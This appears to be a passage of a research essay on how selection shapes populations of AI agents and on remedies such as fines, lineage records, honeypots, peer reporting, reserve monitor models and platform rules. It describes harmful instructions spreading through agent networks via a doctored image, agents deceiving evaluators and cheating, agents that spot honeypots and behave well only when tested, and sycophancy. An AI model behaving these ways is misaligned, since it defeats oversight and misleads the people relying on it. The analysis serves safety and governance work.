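Detecting harmful behaviour early matters because it can spread quickly between agents. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single doctored image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, it would pass 1,000 at step 10 and a million at step 20, so a team that noticed at step 10 would have about a thousandth as many agents to fix as one that noticed at step 20.

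Staff could make cheating decline without removing every instance of it. By Hu and colleagues' rule for when cheating grows, if a cheat doubles each round, removing more than half of the instances before other agents see them would be enough. A trick that agents only learn from one another is therefore easier to contain than a program that can copy itself and hide.

Lineage records would also help when nobody can see the harmful trait. A filter can't find a preference hidden in lists of numbers, but a record of which model generated them would let developers leave them out of later training.

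Deleting something fails when agents can reinvent it, as they did with the message board that OpenAI erased. Records cover only activity within the system that keeps them, so a developer can't easily trace what its agents have left on public wikis. Revoking a signature has no effect on a computer that doesn't check signatures.

### Changing what gets agents copied

Harris proposes that fitness depend on performance on a well-defined computational task. People would allocate computing power according to that performance, instead of judging an AI system's descendants by conversation or inspection. An agent that might charm a human evaluator can't do the same to a program that checks whether a delivery schedule is valid.

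Harris also recommends a limit on fitness, which the convergence theorem requires. A limit can reduce the reward for deception too, but it does not favour honesty. Suppose agents can score up to 7 through ability and another 3 through deception, and scores above 7 bring no extra copies. A fully capable honest agent then leaves as many copies as a deceptive one that scores 10. A deceptive agent that scores only 4 through ability leaves just as many, because deception raises its total to 7.

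The support for this remedy is mathematical. Even an objective criterion can leave something out. In the arithmetic market, the price per token was exact and could not be swayed by flattery, but accuracy collapsed because the market put no price on it.

Fines and liability work through money. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that ignore the warning come home with a catch. A fine could reverse the advantage if

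q × F > g

where q is the chance that the authorities catch an offender, F is the fine and g is the gain from the offence. If the catch is worth $10,000 and the authorities find one offender in twenty, the fine must exceed $200,000. A boat owner with less money than that can't pay, so a higher fine would not deter them. Agents may be harder to police than boats, because investigators must first notice the harm and then work out whose agent caused it.

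Liability also changes only the conduct it covers, which is why sellers in Erlei and Meub's markets could still overcharge.

A large buyer can change which agents are selected by refusing to buy those that fail a safety standard, and it does not need to prove any offence to do so. Suppose public bodies account for 30% of the sales open to an agent. Compliant agents then sell more than the others as long as meeting the standard loses them less than about 43% of their sales to other buyers. The standard has to measure actual safety, because one that measures paperwork will favour agents whose makers are good at paperwork.

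Chassang also proposes that agents report one another's misconduct, an idea taken from research on counterinsurgency. Insurgents depend on staying hidden among a larger population, and people are more willing to inform on them when the government provides security and useful services. No central monitor can follow every exchange among thousands of agents, so developers could train agents to recognise misconduct, preserve the evidence and explain it briefly to people or other agents.

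Some models can already report simple faults, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments. If 100 agents witness a theft and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87%. But copies of one model may not act independently, so they could all stay silent.

Operators who prefer agents that cause no trouble may drop the ones that report it. This selection casts doubt on Chassang's claim that providing information is a stable part of alignment even when agents' other goals change. In Chassang's simulations, principles that did nothing for a farm's growth tended to weaken. Reporting would probably last only if someone rewarded operators for keeping agents that do it.

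### Tests on whole populations

Hammond and colleagues point out that an AI system can work as intended on its own and still contribute to serious harm in a network. They illustrate this with 100 news articles that GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote in different styles. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the article. It got about 96% right at first and under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The number of correct answers fell by an average of only about 6% per rewrite, a drop that a test of one rewrite might well miss.

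One recommendation is to test each agent with many kinds of partner, including hostile ones. Developers could also train agents in settings that reward cooperation, starting with easy ones. Another recommendation, for the network as a whole, is to measure how often agents deal with one another instead of with people, whether clusters form, and which agents become central. Using a variety of underlying models and releasing updates gradually would make it less likely that all agents fail at once.

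Another suggestion is the honeypot, a test that gives an agent a chance to misbehave while apparently unobserved. An agent that misbehaves in 5% of honeypots has a 95% chance of being caught at least once in 60 of them. But if it recognises nine honeypots in ten and behaves well in those, the chance falls to about 26%. Ofria's digital organisms evolved a similar ability to recognise a test, so operators who select agents by honeypot results need to keep changing the honeypots.

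Simulations can test the selection rule. Hammond and colleagues suggest using small models, which are cheaper to run, in place of larger ones, but warn that a simulation simple enough to analyse may not be accurate enough to trust. Different models produced contrasting results in the donor game, so a small model might not respond to selection as the larger one would.

Testers also have to sample, because there are too many possible populations to test them all. Twenty types of agent can form 15,504 different groups of five, not counting groups that include the same type more than once. The population may then change as soon as operators begin copying the winners.

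### Stress tests and models held in reserve

Medical researchers sometimes expose bacteria to antibiotics on purpose, to learn how resistance might evolve. Chassang thinks AI researchers need similar experiments but should run them under similar oversight. Laboratories that test agents behind weak safeguards put everyone else at risk, because the agents may learn to get past safeguards in general. The Hugging Face break-in, which began in tests that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards, supports this concern.

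Chassang suggests that researchers register plans for the riskiest experiments with an independent body. Requirements for containment, logging, access control and incident reports would become stricter with the abilities the experiment might produce, as well as those of the starting model. Biology already has rules of this kind. Since July 28, 2026, US policy has prohibited federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and added federal review for other potentially high-risk work in the life sciences.

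Such oversight can slow safety research. Papadopoulos and colleagues bred ideas that spread between agents, and Hu and colleagues trained models that cheat. Both sets of experiments helped to show how such behaviour spreads, but strict rules might have delayed them.

Chassang also suggests holding some models in reserve. The World Health Organization classes certain antibiotics as reserve drugs, for use when other treatments are inadequate, so that bacteria have less chance to adapt to them. A developer could similarly reserve its most capable model for monitoring and intervention, so that deployed agents would have no chance to learn its weaknesses.

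A reserve model might have helped after the break-in, when the investigators had to analyse the records with one of the two models involved. But a monitor kept apart from the agents it must control is untested on them, and it may share their faults if the same company trained it in much the same way. Holding back the best model is also expensive, and a company would find it hard to do alone while its rivals released theirs.

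### Rules for competition

Bariach and Law argue that developers should invest as seriously in the conditions under which agents interact as in the agents themselves. They call populations "unruly swarms" when their interactions produce behaviour that nobody could predict by aligning each agent separately. Well-behaved agents may still behave badly as a group, and any open environment will also contain agents that are not well behaved. In their fishing example, training more considerate captains would leave more fish for the captains who ignore the warning.

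A platform can change what is selected because it decides who may trade. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes platforms that set rules for interaction, require disclosure and penalise manipulation. Agents that meet on the open internet have no such common rules and no agreed way to settle disputes.

Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer something like existing markets, where different institutions hold different powers. Platforms also compete for business, and if a strict platform loses sellers to a lax one, selection among platforms will favour lax ones.

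In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks what could end such pressure altogether. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The historical example is farming, which fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but groups that did not farm gradually had to move or take it up, or they died out.

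Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent such an outcome. A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage. States or other actors could coordinate strongly enough to stop one another from using them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could safely ignore its rivals.

If avoiding an evolutionary future requires at least one of the three conditions, the chance of such a future is at least the chance that all three fail. Assadi doesn't argue for a particular estimate. If each condition has an even chance of arising when the earlier ones have failed, the lower bound is 12.5%. Each would need a chance of about 79% for the bound to fall below 1%.

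AI firms might coordinate by agreeing to keep a person involved in every important decision. Careful firms would then no longer lose business to careless ones, as they do in Hendrycks's example. Each firm could still gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so the firms would need a way to check on one another. Assadi discusses hidden information and the difficulty of making binding commitments as the main obstacles for rational parties, and thinks future technology might reduce them.

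Restraint sometimes lasts even when it makes those who practise it less competitive. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and relaxing the rules might make those countries more competitive. But such restraint may depend on technology changing too quickly for the most competitive practices to take over. Rapid change may protect restraint less among AI agents, because operators can copy them so quickly. In most runs of the token market, one founder's descendants had taken over within 25 rounds.

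Assadi doubts that anyone can easily end competition and warns that trying to do so could create serious risks. A world government, for instance, would have no outside rival to correct its mistakes. A less drastic option is to design the competition, since Assadi does not count competition deliberately set up for a purpose as evolutionary. Firms could keep competing for customers under rules that make harmful agents unprofitable, if some authority could enforce those rules across the whole market.

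### What governments and laboratories have adopted

The European Union's AI Act (2024) and the AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology both address AI risk in general. Rana and Singh say that frameworks like these focus on matters such as intended use, capability, human oversight and monitoring after release. These are necessary, but they don't identify when a system becomes a population of lasting, changeable agents under selection. The AI Act's recitals do mention models that copy themselves or train other models as a possible source of systemic risk, but recitals only explain a law and impose no duties. The American framework is voluntary.

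After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, which changed one of its selection criteria. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, which would let it return to an earlier version if later ones drifted. Both promises cover the companies' own models but not how operators copy and rewrite the agents built on them.
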